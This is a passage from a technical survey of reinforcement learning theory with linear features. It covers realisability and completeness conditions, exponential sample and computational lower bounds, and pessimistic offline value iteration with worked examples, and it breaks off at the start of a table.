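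The appendix also states, incorrectly, that A has at most as many independent columns as there are features, which would limit the proof to MDPs with no more states than features. Maximising over actions can create more independent columns. For example, with one feature and weight w, a state whose actions have features 1 and 0 has value max(w, 0), and a state whose only action has feature 1 has value w. The weights 1 and −1 then give the independent vectors (1, 1) and (0, −1).

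With the spanning condition added, the argument proves that each column of P lies in F. This is still weaker than the proposition, because F includes the reward function. Consider two states that the agent never leaves, with rewards 1 and 0, and let φ = 1 in both. F then contains every function of the two state-action pairs, so closure holds automatically, and the state values span all functions of the state. The transitions are still not linear in φ, although they become linear once the learner appends r to φ.

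Weisz and colleagues (2023) identify more precisely what separates q^π-realisability from linear transitions. They define the range of a state as the largest difference in value that the choice of action there can make under any policy. They prove that if every state in a q^π-realisable MDP has range at least α, then the MDP has linear transitions and rewards, with weight vectors whose length grows in proportion to 1/α.

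The main idea is the same as in Jin and colleagues' proof, which compares two policies that differ only in one state x. One step earlier, the two policies' action values differ by P(x | s, a) times the difference in value at x. This argument fails in Example A because u and v each have range zero, so we cannot determine how likely the agent is to reach them by comparing policies.

### Exponential lower bounds for q\*-realisability

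Under q\*-realisability, the learner has to find only d numbers per step. As in ordinary regression, about d noiseless observations of Q⋆ would be enough, but the learner observes only the rewards that follow its own actions. The expected sum of these rewards equals Q⋆ only if all its later actions are optimal. Bootstrapping from an estimate of the next value does not solve this problem, because the Bellman update of a wrong linear estimate need not be linear.

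*Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) proves that this difficulty is fundamental, since even with a simulator, some MDPs require a number of queries exponential in the smaller of d and H. The construction has exponentially many actions with nearly perpendicular feature vectors, so testing one action reveals little about the rest. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) explains that the construction also relies on an exponentially small difference in value between the best and second-best actions at the last step. Detecting such a difference requires exponentially many noisy samples.

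Wang and colleagues showed that a constant gap between the best and second-best actions does not make online learning easy, despite earlier hopes that it would. Their construction uses m unit vectors v₁, …, v_m in d dimensions, whose pairwise inner products lie between −1/6 and 1/6. There are m actions and m states, plus an end state that gives no reward under the best action. One action a⋆ is secret, and each episode starts in a random state.

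For a state i and an action j, let p = ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ + 1/3, which is between 1/6 and 1/2 when i and j differ. Before the last step, the rules for any state i other than a⋆ are:

| Action in state i | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| a⋆ | ⟨vᵢ, v_{a⋆}⟩ + 1/3 | end state |
| i | 1/8 | end state |
| any other j | −p/3 | j with probability p, otherwise the end state |

The best choice is always a⋆, so V⋆(i) = ⟨vᵢ, v_{a⋆}⟩ + 1/3. Any other action j that differs from i has value

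−p/3 + p(⟨vⱼ, v_{a⋆}⟩ + 1/3) = p⟨vⱼ, v_{a⋆}⟩.

This is linear in the features pvⱼ, which do not depend on the secret, and the unknown weight vector is v_{a⋆}. Action a⋆ fits the same formula because v_{a⋆} has length 1. An extra coordinate covers action i and the end state. In every state, the value of the best action is at least 1/24 higher than that of any other action.

A learner can discover a⋆ only by playing it by chance, out of m actions, or by reaching the last step without falling into the end state, because the rewards there equal Q⋆. Each move avoids the end state with probability at most ½, so for H = 20 the learner reaches the last step at most once in about 500,000 episodes on average. A learner that does neither earns at most 1/8 from a typical starting state, while the optimal value averages about 1/3. The number of episodes required is therefore exponential in the smaller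 of d and H.

The guaranteed number of actions is about e^{d/288}, so it reaches a million only once d is close to 4,000. The bound rules out a general polynomial guarantee, but it does not show that problems with a few dozen features are hard.

A simulator makes this example easy because the learner can query the last step directly. Rewards there are linear in v_{a⋆} and noiseless, so about d queries identify a⋆. Du, Kakade, Wang and Yang showed in 2019 that a simulator and a constant gap are enough in general. The learner first estimates Q⋆ at the last step accurately enough to identify the best action in every state. If it then takes those actions, returns from the step before average to Q⋆, so it can repeat the process backwards. An online learner cannot do this because it may be unable to reach the later steps often enough.

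A simulator therefore gives an exponential advantage here, whereas in tabular problems learning with and without a simulator takes nearly the same number of samples. The lower bound holds even when, for any given state, some policy can reach it with certainty. Wang and colleagues show this by modifying the example so that a⋆ leads to a special state from which the agent can go to any other. The learner still needs exponentially many samples because it has to find a⋆ first.

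They also give two conditions under which a constant gap allows online learning with polynomially many samples. One limits how unevenly a policy's loss is spread over the states it visits. The other limits how much rare, extreme values can dominate linear functions of the features. Each must hold for every policy, with a constant that does not grow exponentially, and both fail in the hard example.

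Wang and colleagues left open whether such bounds require exponentially many actions. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability of Optimal Value Functions* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021) shows that they do not. Even with a simulator, a planner can need exponentially many queries when the number of actions is only of order d^{1/4} or √H, whichever is smaller. Their bound has no constant gap.

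### Online learning under completeness

Completeness removes the problem with regression targets, at least when the learner has a simulator. Jamieson combines least-squares value iteration with an experimental design, so that each regression is accurate at every state-action pair. He proves that the final policy loses at most twice the sum, over the H steps, of the largest regression error at each step. With n samples per step, each of these errors is about dH/√n, so the loss is of order dH²/√n. A total of order d²H⁵/ε² transitions is therefore enough to find an ε-optimal policy.

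As mentioned earlier, completeness has a drawback for online learning, because the usual exploration bonus can destroy linearity. Suppose that L and R again have the same features. L leads to a state whose only action has features (½, ½), while R leads with equal probability to a state with features (1, 0) or one with features (0, 1). For every w, the average next value is (w₁ + w₂)/2 after both actions, as completeness requires. But with Λ = I and β = 1, the average bonus at the next state is 0.71 after L and 1 after R, so no linear function of the shared features can match both.

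Capping values at H causes the same problem. With weights (2H, 0), the average next value is H after either action, but capping each value at H lowers the average after R to H/2. LSVI-UCB uses both a bonus and a cap, so its proof does not work under completeness alone.

ELEANOR, the algorithm of Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (2020), avoids this by expressing uncertainty through the weights. Let ŵₕ be the regression estimate at step h when the next step uses weights w̄ₕ₊₁. The learner may choose any w̄ₕ with

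‖Λₕ^{1/2}(w̄ₕ − ŵₕ)‖ ≤ √β,

and it picks the sequence w̄₁, …, w̄_H that gives the initial state the highest value. Every value function it considers has the form maxₐ ⟨φ(s, a), w⟩, so completeness guarantees that the next regression has a correct linear answer. With high probability the weights of Q⋆ are one of the permitted choices, so the chosen value is at least the optimal one. If completeness holds only approximately, the regret bound of d√(H⁴K) given earlier grows by a term proportional to K times the inherent Bellman error.

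ELEANOR's guarantee shows that completeness is enough for sample-efficient online learning. Jamieson's slides are therefore wrong about sample complexity when they state that completeness is not enough and that a structural assumption such as the linear MDP is necessary. However, completeness does not support the standard exploration bonus.

### Online learning under q^π-realisability

With a simulator, q^π-realisability is enough for the policy iteration methods described earlier, because the learner can restart from chosen states and simulate its current policy. Whether it is also enough for online learning remained an open question until Weisz and colleagues' 2023 paper.

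The approach follows from the result about ranges. In a state with a small range, the choice of action hardly matters, so the agent can take a fixed action there. If the learner treats such states as part of a longer transition between the remaining states, adding up the rewards on the way, the shortened process is a linear MDP. In Example A, skipping u and v leaves L and R with a total reward of 1 each, which is linear in their shared feature. Skipping states with range below ε/H loses at most ε in value over an episode.

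The learner does not know the ranges in advance. The algorithm, SkippyEleanor, keeps an ellipsoid at each step that contains the weight vectors of all policies. A smaller ellipsoid gives a tighter upper limit on each state's range. The algorithm then repeats the following cycle:

1. It guesses which states to skip and finds optimistic weights for the shortened process, in the manner of ELEANOR.
2. It collects episodes with the resulting policy, skipping states at random with a probability that rises as their estimated range falls.
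3. It compares the data with its predictions. If they disagree too much in some direction, it uses that direction to shrink an ellipsoid and starts the cycle again.

Each ellipsoid can shrink only about d times, up to logarithmic factors, so only a limited number of guesses can fail. Once the predictions are consistent and little uncertainty remains along the policy's path, the policy is close to optimal.

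The theorem's bound is of order d⁷H¹¹/ε² interactions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is about 2 × 10²¹ for d = 10, H = 20 and ε = 1, compared with 3 × 10⁹ for LSVI-UCB in a linear MDP. The paper's abstract gives a bound that is only polylogarithmic in d and H, which cannot be correct because tabular problems are q^π-realisable and solving them takes a number of samples proportional to SA.

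### Few samples, but how much computation?

ELEANOR and SkippyEleanor both use a polynomial number of samples, but neither has a known polynomial-time implementation. In ELEANOR, the maximum over actions makes the set of permitted weights non-convex, so a local search may stop at a poor solution. SkippyEleanor must also guess which states to skip, and these guesses affect the regression targets in a highly nonlinear way.

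Researchers have found efficient algorithms for linear Bellman completeness under extra assumptions. Zanette and colleagues' FRANCIS requires every feature direction to be reachable, according to *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026). Later work removed similar exploration assumptions for linear MDPs. Golowich and Moitra dropped the reachability assumption under linear Bellman completeness in *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions* (2024). Their algorithm runs in polynomial time when the number of actions is constant.

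Deterministic transitions are another tractable case, even with many actions. One visit to a state-action pair reveals its next state, so the regression has no transition noise. *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) adds random noise to the estimated weights, but only in directions that the data do not contain. The noise sometimes raises value estimates in these directions, which encourages exploration. Because it changes only the weights, every value function keeps the form that completeness requires. Initial states and rewards may still be random. In March 2026, *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* gave another efficient algorithm for deterministic transitions, but still described an apparent gap between statistical and computational efficiency for the general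 problem.

The first efficient online result for q^π-realisability came in the same month. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for deterministic transitions, where it was previously unclear whether efficient learning was possible. With random transitions, no known online algorithm uses both polynomially many samples and polynomial time. Existing methods must either solve an intractable optimisation problem or call an oracle, a subroutine assumed to be fast.

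None of this proves that efficient algorithms are impossible under completeness or q^π-realisability. The known hardness results concern weaker conditions. Kane, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, consider MDPs in which V⋆ is linear in known state features and Q⋆ is linear in φ. Polynomially many samples are enough to learn these MDPs, but the paper proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can do so unless NP = RP, that is, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. This holds even with deterministic transitions and a constant number of actions.

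The proof turns a logical formula with a single solution into an MDP. A state is an assignment of true or false to the variables. The three actions flip the three variables of a clause that the current assignment violates, and at least one of these flips brings the assignment closer to the solution. The optimal value is a polynomial in the distance to the solution, so it is linear in products of the variables, with unknown weights that encode the solution. The reduction can simulate the MDP without the solution, because episodes that run out of time earn a reward so rarely that those rewards can be replaced with zero. A learner that finds a good policy therefore solves the formula.

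*Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) shows that linear action values for many policies are still not enough for computationally efficient learning. It studies conditions between q\*-realisability and q^π-realisability, where the action values are linear for every policy in a given set, such as softmax policies. Softmax policies choose actions at random and favour those with higher scores. The proof again translates logical formulas into MDPs in polynomial time.

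### What the 2026 refutation changes

Liu, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, strengthened Kane and colleagues' result from "not polynomial" to a running time exponential in the feature dimension and the horizon. Their proof assumes the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that even randomised algorithms need time exponential in the number of variables to solve 3-SAT. OpenAI refuted this hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*.

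The exponential bound of 2023 is therefore no longer supported, nor is a quasi-polynomial bound that Kane and colleagues derived from the same hypothesis. The reductions remain correct. They show that a subexponential learning algorithm would give a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT, but this is no longer a contradiction, because such a 3-SAT algorithm exists.

Kane and colleagues' main result still holds because it assumes only that NP and RP differ, and the refutation leaves P versus NP open. The lower bounds of Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári and of Wang and colleagues also hold, because they are on the number of samples and apply even to learners with unlimited computing power.

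The refutation does not provide an efficient learning algorithm either. The reductions turn formulas into MDPs, so a faster method for 3-SAT solves the MDPs that come from formulas but may not help with other MDPs. The running time needed for MDPs with linear V⋆ and Q⋆ could now be anywhere between slightly more than polynomial and exponential.

The table lists what learners can achieve when each condition holds exactly. "Polynomial" means polynomial in d, H and 1/ε, and in the inverse of the gap where there is one.

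| Condition | Samples with a simulator | Samples online | Polynomial-time online learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear MDP | polynomial | polynomial | yes |
| Linear Bellman completeness | polynomial | polynomial | with a constant number of actions or deterministic transitions; otherwise open |
| q^π-realisability | polynomial | polynomial | with deterministic transitions; otherwise open |
| V⋆ and Q⋆ both linear at every state | polynomial | polynomial | impossible in general unless NP = RP |
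| q\*-realisability with a constant gap | polynomial | exponential | impossible in general |
| q\*-realisability | exponential | exponential | impossible in general |

The fourth row requires V⋆ to be linear at every state, including states that the agent never reaches. In Wang and colleagues' example, V⋆ is linear in the features (vᵢ, 1) at every state i except a⋆, which the agent can visit only by starting there. This exception is enough to make the required number of samples exponential.

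## Learning from a fixed dataset that covers only a good policy

An offline learner has only n recorded trajectories and cannot explore to collect more. In a linear MDP, it can still compete with any policy whose feature directions the dataset covers, even if the dataset misses other directions and the learner doesn't know which policy is covered.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) proved the central result in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* They assume only that, given a recorded state and action, the reward and next state come from the MDP. Whoever collected the data may have chosen the actions in any way, including in response to earlier outcomes. The loss of the learned policy π̂ against a comparison policy π is V₁^π(s₁) − V₁^π̂(s₁).

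### Four measures of coverage

Let ρ be the distribution of state-action pairs in the data at one step, and let Σ be the average of φφᵀ under ρ. Let E_π be the average over the pairs that π visits at that step, and let φ̄ = E_π[φ]. Each condition below must hold at every step.

| Measure | Condition |
|---|---|
| Density ratios for all policies | every policy visits every pair (s, a) with probability at most Cρ(s, a) |
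| Full coverage | the smallest eigenvalue of Σ is at least κ > 0 |
| Feature coverage of π | E_π[φᵀΣ⁻¹φ] is bounded |
| Average-feature coverage of π | φ̄ᵀΣ⁻¹φ̄ is bounded |

If Σ has no inverse, the last two quantities are finite only when their vectors lie in the span of the data. With n observations, Λ is about nΣ + λI, so φᵀΛ⁻¹φ is roughly φᵀΣ⁻¹φ divided by n in directions the data cover well.

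The density-ratio condition is hard to satisfy in large problems. Che gives the example of Go, where almost every state-action pair is reachable by some policy. If the initial state offers a million actions, at least one of them makes up no more than a millionth of the data. Some policy always takes that action, so C is at least a million. Full coverage avoids this dependence on the number of actions, because κ can be as large as 1/d however many actions there are.

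Full coverage does not imply bounded density ratios, nor the reverse. In the running example, with features (1, x)/√2, data at x = −1 and x = 1 give full coverage, but a policy that picks x = 0 has an infinite density ratio. Conversely, if no policy can reach some feature direction, Σ has a zero eigenvalue, but the density ratios may still be small.

Each of the two conditions implies feature coverage of every policy. Under full coverage, φᵀΣ⁻¹φ is at most 1/κ, although κ changes with the coordinates. Under the density-ratio condition, Σ is at least 1/C times the matrix Σ_π = E_π[φφᵀ], so

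E_π[φᵀΣ⁻¹φ] = trace(Σ_πΣ⁻¹) ≤ Cd.

This argument uses only the density ratio of π, so a bound on that ratio, which Che calls single-policy coverage, is enough for feature coverage of π.

Average-feature coverage is weaker still, because the uncovered parts of different feature vectors may cancel. Gabbianelli, Neu and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for Linear MDPs*, construct an example with two states that the agent visits equally often, whatever it does:

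| State | Action a: features, reward | Action b: features, reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0, 1), 4 | (1, 1, 1), 2 |
| 2 | (0, 4, 1), 4 | (−1, −1, 1), −2 |

The optimal policy always takes a, while the policy that collected the data takes it with probability ε. The optimal policy's average feature vector is φ̄ = (2, 2, 1). If ε = 0.01, φᵀΣ⁻¹φ is about 105 for action a in either state, but φ̄ᵀΣ⁻¹φ̄ is only 4.8. This is because φ̄ equals 3/2 times b's features in state 1 minus 1/2 times b's features in state 2. A learner that had seen only action b could therefore work out that a earns 3/2 × 2 − 1/2 × (−2) = 4 on average, although it could not tell what a earns in each state.

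### Why ordinary value iteration fails

Least-squares value iteration without a bonus picks the action with the highest estimate, even if the estimate has little data behind it. A missing direction can mislead it without any noise. Take a one-step version of the running example in which the reward is (1−x)/2 and the agent can choose x = −1, x = ½ or x = 1. Every observation in the dataset has x = ½ and reward 0.25. Many linear functions fit these data, and with a large n ridge regression returns approximately the one with the shortest weight vector, 0.2 + 0.1x:

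| Action | Estimate | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| x = −1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| x = ½ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| x = 1 | 0.30 | 0 |

The learner chooses x = 1 and earns nothing, although the dataset contains an action that reliably earns 0.25. More observations at x = ½ do not help.

Noise causes a similar problem when some actions are rare in the data. Suppose one action has a mean reward of ½ and appears 10,000 times, while a hundred actions with a mean reward of 0 appear once each, with noise of standard deviation 1. The highest of the hundred single observations is about 2.5 on average, and the chance that all of them fall below ½ is about 10⁻¹⁶. Jin, Yang and Wang call this effect spurious correlation. The error at any fixed action averages to zero, but the learner uses the same data to choose its action, so it tends to choose one with a large positive error. In problems with more steps, taking the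 maximum over actions carries these overestimates back to earlier steps.

### Pessimistic value iteration

The remedy is to run the backward computation of LSVI-UCB once and subtract the uncertainty term instead of adding it:

Q̂ₕ(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀŵₕ − β√(φ(s, a)ᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ(s, a)).

The algorithm then clips Q̂ₕ to [0, H − h + 1], and the learned policy takes the action with the largest Q̂ₕ. As in LSVI-UCB, λ = 1 and β is of order dH up to logarithmic factors. In the example with the missing direction, β can be 1 because the rewards are noiseless. The penalty is then about 0.95 at x = −1, 0.32 at x = 1 and nearly zero at x = ½, so the learner chooses x = ½ and earns 0.25. It still misses the best action because it has too little information about it.

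The proof assumes that every regression error is at most the penalty at the same pair, which holds with high probability by the covering argument for LSVI-UCB. Define the shortfall

ιₕ(s, a) = rₕ(s, a) + E[V̂ₕ₊₁(s′)] − Q̂ₕ(s, a).

The shortfall is never negative, because the penalty is at least as large as any overestimate, and it is at most twice the penalty. Both bounds still hold after Q̂ₕ is restricted to its allowed range. The correct target is never negative, so raising a negative Q̂ₕ to zero cannot push it above the target. The upper cap never applies because the penalised estimate is already below the target.

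Two comparisons with V̂₁ complete the proof:

1. By the Bellman equation, V₁^π̂ − V̂₁ is the expected sum of shortfalls along the path of π̂. This sum is not negative, so V̂₁ is a lower bound on the value of the learned policy.
2. For any policy π, V̂ₕ(s) is at least the estimate for the action that π takes, since π̂ maximises the estimate. V₁^π − V̂₁ is therefore at most the expected sum of shortfalls along the path of π.

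Adding the two gives

V₁^π(s₁) − V₁^π̂(s₁) ≤ 2β Σₕ E_π[√(φᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ)].

Only the comparison policy's path appears in this bound. The bound for LSVI-UCB depends instead on the learner's own path, and an offline learner cannot collect more data along its path. Jin, Yang and Wang state the theorem for the optimal policy, but the proof never uses optimality, so the bound holds for every π at once. The learner therefore does not need to know which policy has good coverage.

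With tabular features and deterministic transitions, the uncertainty at each step is 1/√(N + λ), where N is the number of times the data contain the comparison policy's state-action pair at that step. No single trajectory has to follow that policy from start to finish. If some trajectories act well before a certain state and others act well after it, the learned policy can combine them and outperform every policy that produced the data.

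The paper's norm convention is stricter than its proof requires. It bounds the integral of ‖μ(s)‖ over states by √d, which rules out the cancellation between signed measures described earlier but also excludes ordinary tabular problems. If a problem has two states, each with one action that leads back to the same state, the integral is 2 but the limit is √2. The proof requires only that weight vectors have length at most order H√d, a condition that tabular problems meet.

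### Rates under single-policy and full coverage

To turn the bound into a rate, suppose that at every step Λ is at least I + (n/C)Σ_π, meaning that the difference has no negative eigenvalues. The constant C measures how thinly the data cover π. Let σ₁, …, σ_r be the non-zero eigenvalues of Σ_π. By Jensen's inequality,

E_π[√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)] ≤ √trace(Σ_πΛ⁻¹) ≤ √(Σⱼ σⱼ/(1 + nσⱼ/C)) ≤ √(Cr/n).

Multiplying by 2β and by the H steps gives a loss of order dH²√(Cr/n), so n = Crd²H⁴/ε² trajectories are enough for a loss of ε. If C is a constant, the loss is of order d^{3/2}H²/√n in general and dH²/√n if the policy's features span only a few dimensions. For d = 10, H = 20, ε = 1 and C = 1, the formula gives 1.6 × 10⁸ trajectories when r = 10 and 1.6 × 10⁷ when r = 1. The first figure is the same as the number of episodes for LSVI-UCB.

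Under full coverage, once n is large enough, φᵀΛ⁻¹φ is at most about 2/(κn) for every pair, so the loss is of order dH²/√(κn). Since κ is at most 1/d, the best possible rate is again d^{3/2}H²/√n. Full coverage therefore gives no better rate than good coverage of the optimal policy alone, but it makes the estimates accurate for every policy.

The proof of the full-coverage rate in Jin, Yang and Wang contains two errors that do not change the result. They assume κ = c/d for a constant c, but then bound the smallest eigenvalue of Λ/n from below by c/2 instead of c/(2d). With the correct bound, their concentration inequality requires n to be at least of order d², but the theorem assumes only order d, up to logarithms. With a matrix Chernoff bound, which controls the relative error of the smallest eigenvalue, the theorem's condition on n is sufficient.

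They also show how to reduce β from order dH to order H√d. The learner splits the trajectories into H groups and uses a different group for the regression at each step. V̂ₕ₊₁ is then independent of the data in the regression at step h, so the proof needs no cover. But each regression has only n/H trajectories, and the loss under full coverage becomes dH^{5/2}/√n, which is an improvement only if H is smaller than d.

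### An example with three features

In a one-step example, three actions have the unit vectors e₁, e₂ and e₃ as their features. The dataset contains these actions 10,000, 100 and 0 times respectively, and λ = 1. In the table, β = 2 and the observed averages are assumed to equal the true means.

| Feature | Observations | Penalty | Mean reward | Ridge estimate | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
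| e₁ | 10,000 | 0.01β | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| e₂ | 100 | 0.1β | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| e₃ | 0 | β | unknown | 0 | 0 |

The dataset does not have full coverage, because the smallest eigenvalue of Σ is zero. A guarantee based on that eigenvalue would give no useful bound, however often e₁ appeared in the data. Pessimistic value iteration chooses e₁, and its loss relative to the policy that always uses e₁ is at most 2 × 0.01β = 0.04.

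The bound stays small even if the comparison policy occasionally uses e₃. If it uses e₃ one time in a hundred and e₁ otherwise, its expected uncertainty is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.02, and the bound rises only to 0.08.

If the best policy always uses e₃, the bound is 2β = 4, which is useless because no loss in this problem exceeds 1. No other algorithm can guarantee a small loss either, because the dataset would look the same whether the mean reward of e₃ were 1 or 0. Suppose a learner picks e₃ with probability p and otherwise picks e₁, the better of the other two actions. It loses 0.4(1−p) if the mean reward of e₃ is 1 and 0.6p if it is 0, and the larger of these losses is at least 0.24 for every p. More observations of e₁ and e₂ do not change this. An analyst can see from Λ that e₃ is missing from the dataset, but cannot tell whether the best policy uses it.

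Plain ridge regression would also avoid e₃ here, because it predicts zero for any direction perpendicular to all the data, and rewards are nonnegative. Its predictions for unseen actions become dangerous when those actions' features overlap with features in the data, as in the earlier example with x = ½.

### How close the bound is to optimal

Even when the data cover the optimal policy, some loss is unavoidable. Jin, Yang and Wang prove this with a problem in which only the first action matters. Each action leads to a good state with its own probability and otherwise to a bad one. The agent stays in whichever state it reaches for the remaining H − 1 steps, earning 1 per step in the good state and 0 in the bad one. Either action 1 or action 2 is slightly more likely than every other action to lead to the good state.

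If each of these two actions appears about n/2 times, the learner cannot reliably tell them apart when their success probabilities differ by a small multiple of 1/√n. A wrong choice then results in a loss of about H/√n. The sum of uncertainties along the optimal path is also of order H/√n, so no algorithm can have a loss much smaller than this sum on every problem.

The upper bound is larger than this by a factor of β. Jin, Yang and Wang describe their method as minimax optimal up to factors of the dimension and horizon, but those factors are large. For d = 10 and H = 20, dH is 200, which corresponds to 40,000 times as many trajectories.

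### Smaller penalties

Variance weighting can narrow the gap, as it does online. *Near-optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning With Linear Representation* combines pessimistic value iteration with estimates of the conditional variance of the next state's value.

Suppose the multiplier of the penalty falls to √d, and C bounds the density ratio of the optimal policy. The total-variance argument then gives a loss of order

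√d · H · √(HCr/n) = √(CrdH³/n).

This reduces the number of trajectories by a factor of dH, from 1.6 × 10⁸ to 8 × 10⁵ in the example with d = r = 10, H = 20, ε = 1 and C = 1. The improvement requires a dataset large enough for accurate variance estimates. Zhang and Sinclair also list this work among results that assume full coverage, which is a stronger condition on the data. Xiong and colleagues pursue the same goal for single agents and for games between several agents in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2022).

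*Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill, 2021) applies pessimism to a whole policy instead of to each state-action pair. Its algorithm has an actor that updates the policy and a critic that evaluates it. The critic uses the weight vectors within a confidence region around the regression estimate that give the policy the lowest initial value.

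Changing the weights at one step by u changes that initial value by φ̄ᵀu, where φ̄ is the policy's average feature vector. The largest possible reduction is therefore proportional to √(φ̄ᵀΛ⁻¹φ̄). Penalising each pair separately reduces the value in proportion to the average of √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), which is at least as large for the same multiplier. In the two-state example with ε = 0.01 and many observations, the reduction from separate penalties is nearly five times as large (√105 compared with √4.8). Gabbianelli and colleagues confirm that the guarantee depends on average-feature coverage, but describe the algorithm as computationally intense and note that it applies only to finite horizons.

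### A primal-dual method for discounted and average rewards

Gabbianelli and colleagues obtain a guarantee that depends on average-feature coverage in problems without a fixed horizon. They start from a linear program whose unknowns are the shares of discounted time the agent spends at each state-action pair. In a linear MDP, the expected reward depends on these shares only through the d-dimensional average feature vector φ̄.

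The algorithm writes φ̄ = Σu and searches over u. This choice makes it possible to learn from recorded transitions without a model, because the gradient with respect to u is the average over the data of

φ(s, a) [r + γV̂(s′) − φ(s, a)ᵀw],

where w holds the current estimate of the action-value weights. The method alternates between three updates:

- It moves u along this gradient to increase the expected reward.
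- It moves w by gradient descent until φᵀw approximates the action values of the current policy.
- It updates the policy by exponential weights.

The method subtracts no penalty, and Gabbianelli and colleagues remark that this goes against the common view that partial coverage requires pessimism. However, they restrict u to a ball of fixed radius. Since φ̄ = Σu, the algorithm cannot choose an average feature vector that points in a direction missing from the data. The restriction therefore partly serves the purpose of a penalty. The radius has to be large enough for the comparison policy, so the learner needs an upper bound on that policy's coverage number in advance, which pessimistic value iteration does not require.

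If the learner knows Σ, a variant of the method needs

d³C̄² log A/((1−γ)⁴ε⁴)

samples, where C̄ bounds φ̄ᵀΣ⁻¹φ̄. Without knowing Σ, the learner can use the version above, which replaces d³ with d² and C̄ with a bound on φ̄ᵀΣ⁻²φ̄. That quantity depends on the coordinates, and it is at least as large when features have length at most 1.

Gabbianelli and colleagues measure ε after multiplying values by 1−γ. In the units used for other discounted results here, the power of 1/(1−γ) is 8 instead of 4. With d = 10, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and C̄ at its minimum of 1, the sample count for known Σ is 10¹⁵, ignoring constants and logarithms. Halving ε multiplies this count by 16, compared with 4 for pessimistic value iteration. They attribute the extra factor of 1/ε² to the nested loop, because every update of u requires many updates of w on new samples. Each sample takes comparatively little computation,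 on the order of dA operations. In 2024, they knew of no computationally efficient algorithm for their setting with the optimal dependence on ε.

A small change extends the method to long-run average rewards, giving the first offline guarantee for that setting. The guarantee requires that every policy's long-run average reward does not depend on the starting state and that differences in its action values are bounded. The theorem also assumes that some linear function of the features equals 1 everywhere, but this is true in every linear MDP because φᵀμ(𝒮) = 1.

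### Adding online exploration

If the best policy needs e₃, the learner has to collect new data, but it can still use the old data. LSVI-UCB can include recorded transitions in Λ and in its regressions from the first episode, provided they come from the same MDP. The determinant argument then bounds the total uncertainty at one step by 2 log(det Λ_end/det Λ_start). For the three features and 10,000 online episodes, the old data lower this bound from about 49 to about 25. The remaining uncertainty comes entirely from e₂ and e₃, so exploration can concentrate on them.

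Exploration may be unnecessary when the data already cover the optimal policy. If d, H and C are constants, following the pessimistic policy learned from n old trajectories loses order 1/√n per episode, or K/√n over K new episodes. This total is less than √K once n exceeds K.

That guarantee can disappear if the environment changes after the data were collected. For example, suppose an agent chooses between two actions that succeed with probabilities α₁ and α₂. This is a linear mixture MDP, with α₁ and α₂ as unknown weights alongside a known constant. In the old environment α₁ = 0.6 and α₂ = 0.5, and the dataset contains only the first action, so it fully covers the optimal policy. In the new environment α₁ is still 0.6, but α₂ may have risen above it. The old data contain no information about the new α₂. If α₂ is within about 1/√K of 0.6, the learner needs order K trials to tell which action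 is better, so its worst-case regret is of order √K, as it would be without any offline data.

Zhang and Sinclair studied this problem for linear mixture MDPs in April 2026. Their algorithm keeps one estimate from online data alone and another from all the data, and uses whichever is more reliable. It needs a known limit Δ on how far the weights may have moved. Its regret is never worse than the online rate of dH²√K. They call the offline data informative if it makes regret grow more slowly than √K.

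Whether this happens depends on Δ and on τ, the smallest eigenvalue of the offline design matrix, so the condition is close to full coverage. When τ is a constant, the offline dataset must be large compared with K, and Δ must be small. If the combined estimate has error e, following it adds roughly eK regret over K episodes, which is below √K only when e is below 1/√K. For 10,000 episodes, the change in the weights must be below about 0.01, ignoring d and H. When τ is small, the ratio Δ/τ must be small, so the environment can change less when coverage is poorer.

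Offline data can be informative even when τ tends to zero. Zhang and Sinclair give a bandit example in which UCB1, a standard optimistic algorithm, collected the data. UCB1 tries poor actions less and less often, so the usual full-coverage condition fails, but regret still grows more slowly than √K if the dataset is large enough and the change in environment is small enough. Zhang and Sinclair also advise against pessimistic estimates in the offline phase, because the best policy for the old environment may do poorly in the new one.

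## Fixed datasets when only the value functions are linear

Pessimistic value iteration relies on linear transitions to make the function that each regression estimates linear in the features. If every policy's action values are linear but the transitions need not be, a learner with online access or a simulator still needs only polynomially many samples. An offline learner may need exponentially many, even when its data cover every feature direction as well as possible.

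### An error that grows at every step

*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) proved this for policy evaluation, which means estimating the value of a given policy. Its example is q^π-realisable, and the smallest eigenvalue of Σ is 1/d at every step, the largest possible. Any algorithm still needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate the policy's value to within a constant.

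Let m = d/2. Each step has m ordinary states and one special state:

| State and action | Features | Next state |
|---|---|---|
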